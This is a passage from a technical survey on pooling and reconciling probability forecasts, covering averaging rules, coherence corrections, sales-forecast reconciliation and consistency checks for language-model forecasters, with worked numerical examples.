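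Extremizing each forecast separately doesn't change the total for an event and its negation if they add up to 1. For example, 0.7 rises by as much as 0.3 falls. But it lowers the total for three or more outcomes. With a coefficient of √3, forecasts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to 0.77. A system that takes a coherent mean and then extremizes each answer separately can therefore produce incoherent forecasts.

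Extremizing also magnifies many existing contradictions. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are both 0.55, scaling raises each to 0.586 and the total from 1.10 to 1.17. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), applying this scaling to the mean forecasts of a group of models raised the squared error on negations by 61%. The error on sets of exclusive outcomes fell by 5%, probably because many of the original totals were above 1.

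Scaling's effect on accuracy varies. It made the Brier score in that experiment slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, but Alur and colleagues found that Platt scaling improved their system enough to match *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records.

### Independence

Even the mean can lose something that all the sources agree on. Suppose two forecasters both consider events A and B independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9, and so gives "A and B" 0.81. The other gives each event 0.1, and so gives "A and B" 0.01. The means are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.41 for "A and B", but independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The GDP constraint failed for the same reason, since it is also a rule about products.

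The averaged forecast is still coherent, but it implies that B has an 82% chance if A happens. That figure is reasonable if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. If A happens, the forecaster who expected both events is probably the right one, so B becomes likely too. The figure is harder to justify if A and B are unrelated, such as an earthquake in Chile and a football result in Norway, and the forecasters differ only in their general confidence.

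Geometric pooling preserves independence in this example, because each of the four combinations of A and B gets a geometric mean of 0.09, or 0.25 after rescaling. It can fail to do so if a further event C splits "A and B" into two outcomes and the forecasters disagree about C, because the geometric means of those two outcomes then add up to less than 0.09. Dietrich and List's 2014 review cites a 1987 proof that all the usual rules fail to preserve independence for some events, unless the rule simply follows one forecaster. They add that a rule need not preserve every agreement that two events are independent, since the events may happen to look independent in everyone's numbers without any causal reason.

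If there is such a reason, the panel can take the premise-based approach, which Dietrich and List (2017) extend to probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. In the example, the panel would average only the forecasts for A and B and then multiply the averages, which gives 0.25.

### Updating on new evidence

Another drawback of the mean is that the result can depend on whether the operator combines forecasts before or after updating them on news. Suppose the two models that favored different election candidates learn only that candidate 2 can't win. Model 1 had candidate 1 ahead of candidate 3 by 8 to 1, so its forecast for candidate 1 rises to 89%. Model 2 had them level, so its forecast is 50%. The operator can combine these updated forecasts or update the forecast that was combined before the news.

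| Probability of candidate 1 | Mean | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Update each model, then combine | 69% | 74% |
| Combine, then update | 82% | 74% |

With the mean, the result depends on whether you average the forecasts before or after updating them. Model 2 had given candidate 2 an 80% chance, so the news counts against that model. Updating the averaged forecast therefore raises model 1's weight from one half to about four fifths, while averaging the updated forecasts keeps the weights equal.

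The order doesn't matter for geometric pooling because the pooled ratio between candidates 1 and 3 depends only on each model's ratio between them. It is the geometric mean of 8 and 1, about 2.8, whether or not candidate 2 is ruled out. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this stability as a key property of the rule.

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) presents the two main theorems. A pooling rule satisfies *marginalization* if the result for an event is the same whether the operator pools the full forecasts or only the forecasts for that event. A rule that satisfies this and respects unanimous forecasts must be a weighted mean. A rule satisfies *external Bayesianity* if the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. The paper concludes that a rule that satisfies this and respects unanimous forecasts must be geometric pooling. According to Dietrich and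 List's 2014 review, the second result needs further technical conditions, because without them the weights in geometric pooling could vary with the forecasts.

No formula that gives weight to more than one forecaster has both properties. Genest showed in 1984 that only a rule that ignores all opinions but one can satisfy two appealing conditions of this kind, and he called such a consensus generally unacceptable.

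Some writers doubt that the conflict matters. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley and, separately, Genest and Zidek in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) argued that a pooled forecast is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one person's beliefs. This is a fair reply about updating but a weak defense of totals like 1.5, because someone who bets or plans on the pooled numbers would lose by them no matter whose beliefs they are.

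*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) disputes that marginalization is an advantage. In its example, a man asks two political science professors whether former US president Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial hypothesis seriously, the man should also disregard that professor's opinion about the address. A rule that uses only the answers about the address discards this information. Similarly, a bad answer to one question can be a reason to trust a language model less on others.

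### Rules used by crowds of language models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, the best-known early study of a crowd of models, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 31 yes/no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They queried each model three times per question and took the median of all the answers. The crowd's Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4, the best model in the crowd, did better alone, with a score of 0.15.

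The models also leaned toward yes. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. A median can't remove a bias that most of the models share. If the models lean toward yes however a question is worded, their forecasts for an event and its negation will add up to more than 100%, and so will the medians.

Later systems use a variety of rules:

- ForecastBench, the benchmark with linked subquestions, has baselines that combine nine forecasts from three models and three prompts. Peng and colleagues report that these compare the median, the geometric mean and a version based on log-odds. Without rescaling, the geometric mean fails even on negation. If two models give an event 0.8 and 0.1, the results are 0.28 for the event and 0.42 for its negation.
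- *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* uses its median of five samples both for the outcome of a merger and for the number of days until it closes. GPT-5 then checks the five written reports for inconsistencies, but the probabilities come straight from the medians.
- Alur and colleagues compared three rules for combining ten forecasts on 1,610 questions. The Brier scores were 0.1138 for the median, 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1142 for a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts.

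These last scores are so close that accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one rule over another, but coherence is a reason to choose the mean when the questions are linked.

Douven found larger differences. He asked 15 models, without web access, about events from the prediction market Manifold and scored the rules on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. A logistic regression, trained on 160 earlier questions to weight the models, scored 0.241. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

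Learned rules like this can be more accurate without being coherent. Douven also trained a neural network to combine the forecasts and then searched for simple formulas that imitate it. One of them uses only the difference between two models' forecasts:

combined forecast = 1/(1 + e^(h − g)),

where g is the forecast of Gemini Pro and h that of Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, much better than the mean of all 15 models. But if the two models agree, it returns 50% whatever they forecast. For an election with ten candidates on whom they agree, the combined probabilities would add up to 500%. The formula's score is also less impressive than it looks. Its results always lie between 27% and 73%, which protects it from the large penalties that confident errors bring.

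Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Douven appears to have checked whether the combined answers to related questions were coherent. Both scored each question separately, which can't reveal contradictions between answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* did measure these contradictions, and the mean forecasts of its models violated all three kinds of relation it tested. This can happen because the mean preserves coherence only if the sources are coherent. Averaging repeated answers may still cancel some random contradictions, an effect measured below with stock-return forecasts.

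Incoherent forecasts can be repaired before or after they are combined. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, gives the example of two influenza experts. Amira assigns probability 0.5 to a pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6. One repair adds the same amount to both of an expert's numbers so that they total 1. Amira's forecast becomes 0.7 and 0.3, and Benito's becomes 0.3 and 0.7, so the mean is 0.5 for each outcome. Averaging first and then repairing gives the same result.

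If the repair multiplies both numbers by the same factor, the result depends on whether the forecasts are repaired or averaged first. Repairing first raises Amira's forecast of a pandemic to 0.83 and Benito's to 0.25, for a mean of 0.54, while averaging first again gives 0.5. Pettigrew proves that the order doesn't matter when the additive repair is used with the mean, or the multiplicative repair with geometric pooling. This holds for any set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, as long as the additive repair doesn't push any probability below 0.

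## Human forecasting panels corrected to the nearest coherent forecast

Amira and Benito each gave both of the probabilities that the panel needed. Members of larger panels often skip questions or contradict themselves. Plain averaging is safe only if every expert is coherent and answers every question, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example in which each of three judges skips one question:

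| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Mean | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | – | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each judge's answers are coherent, but the mean makes "A and B" more likely than B alone. Bob's answers imply that B has a probability of at least 0.40. He skipped the question about B, so his opinion raises the mean for "A and B" without raising the mean for B.

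The last column applies the *coherent approximation principle*, which the psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed in 2006. It pools all the judgments and finds the coherent forecast with the smallest total squared distance to them. If judge i gave event E the probability q(i,E), the panel's forecast p minimizes the sum of

(p(E) − q(i,E))²

over all the answers that the judges gave. A skipped question adds no term to the sum, and a judge's contradictory answers all count.

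An equivalent method averages the answers to each question, then finds the coherent forecast nearest to those averages, weighting each average by its number of answers. In the example, every question has two answers, so the repair moves 0.10 and 0.20 by the same amount, to 0.15. If all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the result is the plain mean.

The principle also has a statistical justification. If the judgments are coherent probabilities plus independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, the nearest coherent forecast is the maximum-likelihood estimate of those probabilities. Errors that the judges share aren't independent, and the correction can't remove them.

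### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

De Finetti proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Predd and colleagues extended this to every continuous *proper scoring rule*, meaning a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for stating exactly the probability they believe. Each such rule has a matching distance, and the coherent forecast nearest to the incoherent one by that distance always gets a lower total penalty. No other forecast can beat a coherent forecast in this way.

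The distance that matches the Brier score is squared distance. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, the nearest coherent forecast gives 0.5 to each.

| Squared error | On A | On not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens, before repair | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| A happens, after repair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A doesn't happen, before repair | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| A doesn't happen, after repair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

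The theorem guarantees only a better total. Here the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50 in both cases, but one of the two answers always gets worse. If A happens, someone who cared only about A would have done better to keep the original 0.6.

In the proof, the forecast is a point, and each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s. The total squared error is the squared distance between the two. The repaired forecast is the coherent point nearest the original. Because the coherent set is convex and contains every outcome, the lines from the repaired forecast to the original and to any outcome form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the original forecast's squared distance to the outcome is therefore at least the repaired forecast's squared distance plus the squared length of the correction.

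The guaranteed improvement is therefore the squared length of the correction, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in the example. A forecast that is badly wrong but only slightly incoherent is guaranteed only a small improvement.

For the panel of Alice, Bob and Chris, most of the guaranteed improvement comes from averaging. Replacing their six answers with the mean for each question lowers the total squared error by 0.111 whatever happens. Making the means coherent lowers it by at least another 0.01, and by 0.21 if B happens without A, an outcome for which the incoherent means implied a negative probability.

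The guarantee can fail if the distance doesn't match the scoring rule. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for each candidate is −ln of the probability given to what happened, a win or a loss, and the three penalties are added. If the third candidate wins, the corrected forecast therefore gets an infinite penalty and the original does not. The distance that matches the logarithmic score gives about 0.484, 0.484 and 0.032, which has a lower total penalty than the original whoever wins.

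### Correcting small groups of events in turn

Finding the nearest coherent forecast is NP-hard in general. The direct method needs a variable for every possible world, and 30 basic events allow more than a billion worlds. Osherson and Vardi used a randomized search that took hours on a panel of ordinary size.

Predd and colleagues use *alternating projection*, which corrects the forecasts for small groups of related events, one group at a time. One group might contain an event and its negation, and another might contain a conjunction and its two parts. The algorithm replaces the first group's forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, does the same for each remaining group, then repeats the cycle. ArbitrageForecaster, a method for language models described in the next section, also works on small groups of related questions.

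Suppose the stated probabilities are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for not-A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for "A and B".

| | A | Not-A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| After correcting A and not-A | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| After correcting A, B and "A and B" | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| After a second pass | 0.678 | 0.317 | 0.661 | 0.339 |
| Limit | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.660 | 0.340 |

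The first correction makes A and not-A add up to 1. The second is needed because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and the fourth inequality for a conjunction allows at most 1. It removes the excess by moving each of the three numbers by 0.033, but then A and not-A add up to only 0.967. Each pass through the corrections leaves a smaller discrepancy than the one before.

The theorem applies to every step, because each step finds the nearest point in a convex set that contains all possible outcomes. The total squared error therefore never rises, so an operator can stop after any number of passes without losing accuracy overall.

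Forecasts can be coherent within each group of events but incoherent overall. Suppose A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5, and every pair of them has a probability of 0 of happening together. The forecasts for any two of these events are coherent, but all three together are not, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to 1.5. Correcting larger groups catches more of these contradictions but takes longer. The final forecast also may not be exactly the nearest one that satisfies the constraints.

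Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing sets of human forecasts. Business students forecast stock prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local property and pollution. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 combinations such as "p and not q". The table gives average Brier scores.

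| | Stocks | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 17 |
| Original answers | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person corrected alone | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain mean of the panel | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Corrected panel forecast | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

The original answers on stocks and housing scored worse than answering 50% to everything, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The corrected panel forecast had the best score on all five sets, but it beat the plain mean by only 0.005 to 0.041. The theorem implies that the correction lowers the Brier score, so only the size of the improvement is evidence about these panels.

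A second measure, which has no such guarantee, subtracts the average forecast for events that didn't happen from the average for events that did, so higher is better. Correcting each person's forecasts separately raised it on all five sets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 on stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 on housing. The corrected panel forecast beat the plain mean on four sets and tied on the fifth, but it did worse than the individually corrected forecasts on four. By this measure, the benefit came from removing people's own contradictions, and combining their forecasts usually reduced it.

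The algorithm needed no more than ten passes on any of the sets. It corrected the stock panel's 1,598 forecasts in about 10 seconds on a computer with a 1 GHz processor. It was faster than the exact method and almost as accurate. When each person's stock forecasts were corrected separately, the average Brier score was 0.273 with the algorithm and 0.272 with the exact method.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

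A person's contradictions may also indicate how carefully they forecast. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied this idea to nearly half a million probability estimates for events related to the 2008 US presidential election, roughly 30 from each of about 16,000 people. The algorithm weighted each person by a measure of likely credibility, such as how coherent their own answers were, and then found the nearest coherent forecast for the whole panel.

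Suppose one judge gives an election candidate a 0.8 chance of winning and a 0.2 chance of losing, while another gives 0.9 to both. With equal weights, the nearest coherent forecast gives the candidate a 0.65 chance of winning. If the second judge's answers count a quarter as much as the first's, the result is 0.74. The lower weight reduces the effect of the second judge's contradiction on the panel's forecast, and calculating the weights doesn't require knowing the election result.

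Wang and colleagues tried weighting by two measures of credibility. Both significantly improved accuracy over the unweighted algorithm and took about as long to run. The large panel makes this a strong test of speed, but it is a weaker test of accuracy because all the questions concerned one election and their outcomes were closely related. If the winning party did better than expected in one state, it probably did so in others.

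The election panel already had many linked questions, but an operator with only one question can add some. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) describes asking each forecaster for extra probabilities related to the event of interest. These answers help correct the forecaster's original answer and determine the forecaster's weight in the panel. In two studies, correction and weighting together improved accuracy over a simple average by 30% at best.

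Coherence is only an indirect sign of knowledge. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets full weight, while an expert who misreads one negation loses some. Coherence weights therefore work best when the same carelessness causes both contradictions and inaccurate forecasts. An operator with enough past outcomes can measure accuracy directly, as Peng and colleagues did with their pairs of models.

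### Two directions of the same distance

The nearest coherent forecast depends on the distance, even when there is only one event and the experts merely disagree about it. Hess and Levine compare two distances based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For probabilities p and q of a single event, it is

D(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This divergence is the extra logarithmic penalty a forecaster should expect for stating q if the true probability is p. Swapping p and q gives a different number, so the divergence can measure the distance between the panel's forecast p and an expert's estimate q in two ways.

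Suppose n experts give estimates q₁ to qₙ of the same event. Minimizing the sum of D(p,qᵢ) requires its derivative with respect to p to be zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = the mean of ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)).

Two of the usual rules for combining estimates come from minimizing the same divergence D with its arguments swapped. Minimizing the sum of D(p,qᵢ) over the individual estimates qᵢ gives a combined estimate p whose odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds. Minimizing the sum of D(qᵢ,p) makes p the mean of the qᵢ. For estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the first rule gives 0.27 and the second gives 0.30.

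The distances differ much more when the estimates strongly contradict each other. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the estimates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Nearest by D(p,q) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Nearest by D(q,p) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Nearest by squared distance | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |

D(p,q) gives extreme estimates more weight, so the 0.99 estimate falls much less than under the other two distances. It also matches the logarithmic score, and Hess and Levine recommend it for forecasters who want to correct their own answers before they are scored by that rule.

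They recommend D(q,p) for merging independent sources of information. Suppose each expert has watched a number of independent trials of an event and reports the share in which it occurred. The coherent forecast that makes these reports most likely is the nearest one by D(q,p), with each expert weighted by the number of trials they watched.

The choice between D(p,q) and D(q,p) may matter little for picking the most likely answer. Hess and Levine guessed a missing letter in five-letter words by merging two sources, one based on the letters before the gap and the other on the letters after it. The most probable letter was correct about 34% of the time with D(p,q) and 33% with D(q,p).

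### Restating a belief should not change the result

Pooling every stated number lets forecasters gain influence by repeating themselves. Suppose one forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. The forecast nearest to both by squared distance is 0.6. If the second forecaster also states that not-A has a probability of 0.6, the panel's forecast for A falls to 0.53, although this adds no information. Distance-based voting had the same problem when the court added a question about damages.

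Hess and Levine call the missing property *content invariance*. In their example, a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. If it rains only when there are clouds and is sunny whenever there are none, these forecasts imply a 30% chance of sun and a 30% chance of clouds without rain. A content-invariant rule gives the same result whether or not the meteorologist states those two numbers.

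Their solution has three steps:

1. Work out which other probabilities follow from each expert's stated ones.
2. Measure the expert's distance from the panel's forecast over this whole set of events, or over a smaller set of basic events from which the rest follow.
3. Divide by the number of events in the set, so that an expert who answers more questions doesn't automatically gain influence.

Inferences can change the result a lot. Hess and Levine give an abstract example that we can read as an election with four candidates. The first expert gives a 50% chance that candidate 1 or 2 wins and a 90% chance that candidate 1, 2 or 3 wins. The second gives a 30% chance to candidate 1 or 2, 20% to candidate 2 or 3, and 60% to candidate 4.

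Only the second expert gave a number for "2 or 3", but the first expert's answers imply a 40% chance for candidate 3, and so at least 40% for "2 or 3". Computed from only the stated numbers with the distance D(p,q), the panel's forecast for "2 or 3" is 25%. The three content-invariant versions give forecasts between 42% and 46%.

This approach requires the operator to make each expert's answers coherent first, because contradictory answers don't imply a single set of probabilities. The number of events whose probabilities follow from the answers can also double with each extra answer, so Hess and Levine suggest the smaller set.

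### Sales forecasts that must add up

Companies and governments face a similar problem with quantities. Separate models may predict sales for each region and for the whole country, and the regional figures rarely add up to the national one. Statisticians call forecasts that add up "coherent", although no probabilities are involved, and they call the repair *forecast reconciliation*. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, trace the method to 1942, when Richard Stone and colleagues adjusted unreliable figures to satisfy accounting rules.

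Let x be the list of original forecasts, and let C be a matrix with one row for each constraint, so that Cx = 0 when the forecasts add up. The reconciled forecasts are

x − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹Cx,

where C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped, and W is a *weight matrix* that determines which forecasts move most. The term Cx is the list of gaps, and the matrices in front of it distribute those gaps among the forecasts.

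Suppose the models predict national sales of 100, northern sales of 40 and southern sales of 50. The constraint is national − north − south = 0, so C is the single row (1, −1, −1) and the gap is 10. If W is the identity matrix, each forecast moves by a third of the gap. If W has the forecasts' error variances on its diagonal, each forecast moves in proportion to its variance. The last row assumes variances of 4, 1 and 5.

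| | National | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Equal weights | 96.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| Weighted by error variance | 96 | 41 | 55 |

The north's forecast changes least in the last row because its model has been the most reliable. A fuller version also uses the covariances between the models' past errors. Covariances are hard to estimate when there are many series and little history, so forecasters often shrink the estimates toward zero.

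With equal weights, the correction reduces the total squared error by exactly the correction's squared length, which is 33.3 here, because the true figures satisfy the constraint and the feasible set is a flat plane. If both regions turn out to sell 45, the total squared error falls from 150 to 116.7, but the southern forecast's squared error rises from 25 to 69.

### How much reconciliation improves accuracy

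Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) argue in *Hierarchical forecasting* that much of the improvement often reported in studies of reconciliation may come from combining information, although these studies credit the constraint that forecasts must add up. If every forecast were the expected value given the same information, the forecasts would add up without reconciliation. In most studies, each model uses only the history of its own series, so reconciliation also lets each forecast benefit from the other series' data.

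Nguyen and colleagues separate the two effects with a simulation in which one hidden factor drives two regional series. They compare reconciliation with a regression that predicts each series from all three forecasts. The regression's predictions add up automatically because the past figures do and all three equations use the same predictors. The table gives the sum of the three mean squared errors over 10,000 forecasts.

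| | Each model sees only its own series | One regional model also knows the hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Reconciled, equal weights | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| Reconciled, error covariances | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Regression on all forecasts | 8.484 | 3.952 |

In the first case, reconciliation reduced the error by less than half a percent. In the second, using the error covariances nearly halved it, because the better-informed model's forecast could correct the others. The regression reached the theoretical minimum of 4, apart from simulation error. Both cases had the same constraint, so the much larger gain in the second came from the extra information.

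Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on 112 monthly series of Australian tourism, covering the national total and figures for states, zones and regions. With one common type of base model, the standard methods hardly improved the national forecasts. The best version of the regression reduced the mean squared error of those forecasts by 6.3% over the following 12 months, and reduced the average error across all the series by more than 10%. However, some of the other versions they tried made the forecasts worse in a few cases, so an operator who had to choose a version in advance might gain less.

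### Answers that add up but serve different purposes

Many forecasts can satisfy the same constraint, and *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) shows how much the choice between them can matter. In its example, two stores have expected sales of 40 and 60 units, with variances of 400 and 100. Management then supplies a total of 85. A shortage costs 9 per unit at store 1 and 1.5 at store 2, and each unsold unit costs 1 at either store. The last column gives the expected cost of stocking the stores according to each answer.

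| Method | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sales if the total is known to be 85 | 27.5 | 57.5 | 147.0 |
| Smallest change to the probabilities that makes expected total sales 85 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 140.6 |
| Nearest forecast, equal weights | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123.2 |
| Nearest forecast, weighted by variance | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144.3 |
| Cheapest way to divide 85 units of stock | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91.1 |
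| Equal split by company policy | 42.5 | 42.5 | 96.9 |

All six rows add up to 85, so they would all pass a consistency check. The first four are revised sales forecasts, and three of them make most of the reduction at store 1 because its sales are less certain. The cheapest allocation instead sends extra stock there, because its sales are less certain and running out is expensive. A manager who divided the stock using the variance-weighted forecast would pay 58% more than necessary, though the forecast may still be a good estimate of sales.

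Hu and Kang's second objection concerns *quantiles*, such as the 95th percentile, which is the level that sales have a 95% chance of not exceeding. The percentiles of the parts needn't add up to the percentile of the total. Suppose two machines each have an independent 4% chance of failing. The 95th percentile is zero failures for each machine but one for the pair, because the chance of at least one failure is 7.8%.

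For regional sales, adding the 95th percentiles usually overstates the national one instead, because all the regions are unlikely to have an exceptionally good quarter at once. Using quarterly Australian tourism data, Hu and Kang compared the sum of the regional 95th percentiles with the national 95th percentile they got by adding up the regional distributions first. The median difference was 160% of the width of the national 90% prediction interval. This result comes from one country's data and a model with normally distributed errors, so it shows that the gap can be very large but not how large it usually is.

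Even means can break a constraint that every possible outcome satisfies, if the constraint involves a product. In one of Hu and Kang's examples, there are two equally likely futures:

| | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Future 2 | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Mean | 25 | 150 | 15% |

The means imply a rate of 25/150, or 16.7%, not 15%. The mean GDP estimates had the same problem, but here it arises within a single forecaster's distribution. All three means are correct, so moving them to the nearest consistent set would make at least one of them wrong.

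## Ten consistency checks for language model forecasters

Consistency checks don't need correct answers, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed them for judging models that outperform people. They tried the idea on three tasks:

- *Chess*: Rotating or mirroring some positions, which shouldn't affect who is winning, changed a player's chances by up to 69% according to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays at a superhuman level.
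- *Forecasts*: GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 58.8% of 51 groups of questions.
- *Legal decisions*: GPT-3.5-Turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when their criminal records were worse.

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each kind of contradiction, so they couldn't add up the results. Paleka and colleagues later put ten checks on a common scale and compared the results with forecasting accuracy.

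### The ten conditions

For each check, a model estimates the probabilities of two to four related events in separate conversations. In the table, "B if A" is a conditional question, which counts only if A happens.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
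| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The last condition requires a forecast to equal the average of what it would become after learning whether B happens. Suppose a model gives a recession a 30% chance if interest rates rise and a 10% chance if they don't. If it gives a rate rise a 50% chance, its overall forecast for a recession must be 20%.

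Passing all ten checks doesn't guarantee that a larger set of forecasts is coherent, which the linear program in the next section tests directly.

### Profit against a logarithmic market maker

A bookmaker who never changed prices could lose an unlimited amount to a Dutch book, because the bettor could keep repeating the same bets. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, which changes its price with every trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and one of these amounts is always negative.

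Suppose the model gives A the probability a and not-A the probability b. The trader moves the price of A to q and the price of not-A to 1 − q. The total profit is:

- 2 ln q − ln a − ln(1 − b) if A happens
- 2 ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if A doesn't happen

Raising q increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That gives

q/(1 − q) = √(a(1 − b)/((1 − a)b)).

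The new odds are the geometric mean of the odds that the model stated for A and the odds that its answer on not-A implies. Putting this q back into either line gives the arbitrage profit:

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √0.2 = 0.447 and √0.3 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so the profit is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the failure threshold for all ten checks. A model therefore fails the negation check if its probabilities for an event and its opposite are both near 50% and add up to 110%.

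The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so answers of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001. The profit is also larger when answers are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 yield 0.057, although their sum is off from 1 by 0.1, the same as for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. One answer gives an event a 1% chance while the other implies 11%, which is a proportionally larger disagreement than 50% versus 60%.

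In the conditional check, bets on "B if A" are void when A doesn't happen. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.4 to "B if A" and 0.3 to "A and B". The first two answers imply 0.2 for "A and B", and the arbitrage profit is −2 ln(√(0.2 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.7)), or 0.013, so the model fails the check. For most of the other checks, Paleka and colleagues find the best prices numerically.

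### Allowing for random error

The second measure, which Paleka and colleagues call *frequentist*, asks whether chance could explain a contradiction. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports the share of simulations in which an event occurs. If the true probability is p, these reports have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the negation check, the measure divides the gap by the expected spread of the two answers:

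|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)).

A small constant prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues assume 400 simulations and allow a gap of 2.58 standard deviations. A larger gap would occur by chance only 1% of the time. The threshold is therefore 2.58/√400 = 0.129. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail.

The two measures agree on such ordinary cases but weigh extreme answers differently. If a model gives 0.01 to both A and not-A, the arbitrage profit is about 320 times as large as for 0.5 and 0.6, while the frequentist score is only about 48 times as large. A few overconfident contradictions can therefore dominate a model's average arbitrage profit. But the profit has a natural unit, so a trader's gains from different checks can be added together. Using both measures shows which findings depend on the choice of measure.

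### Writing, linking and verifying the questions

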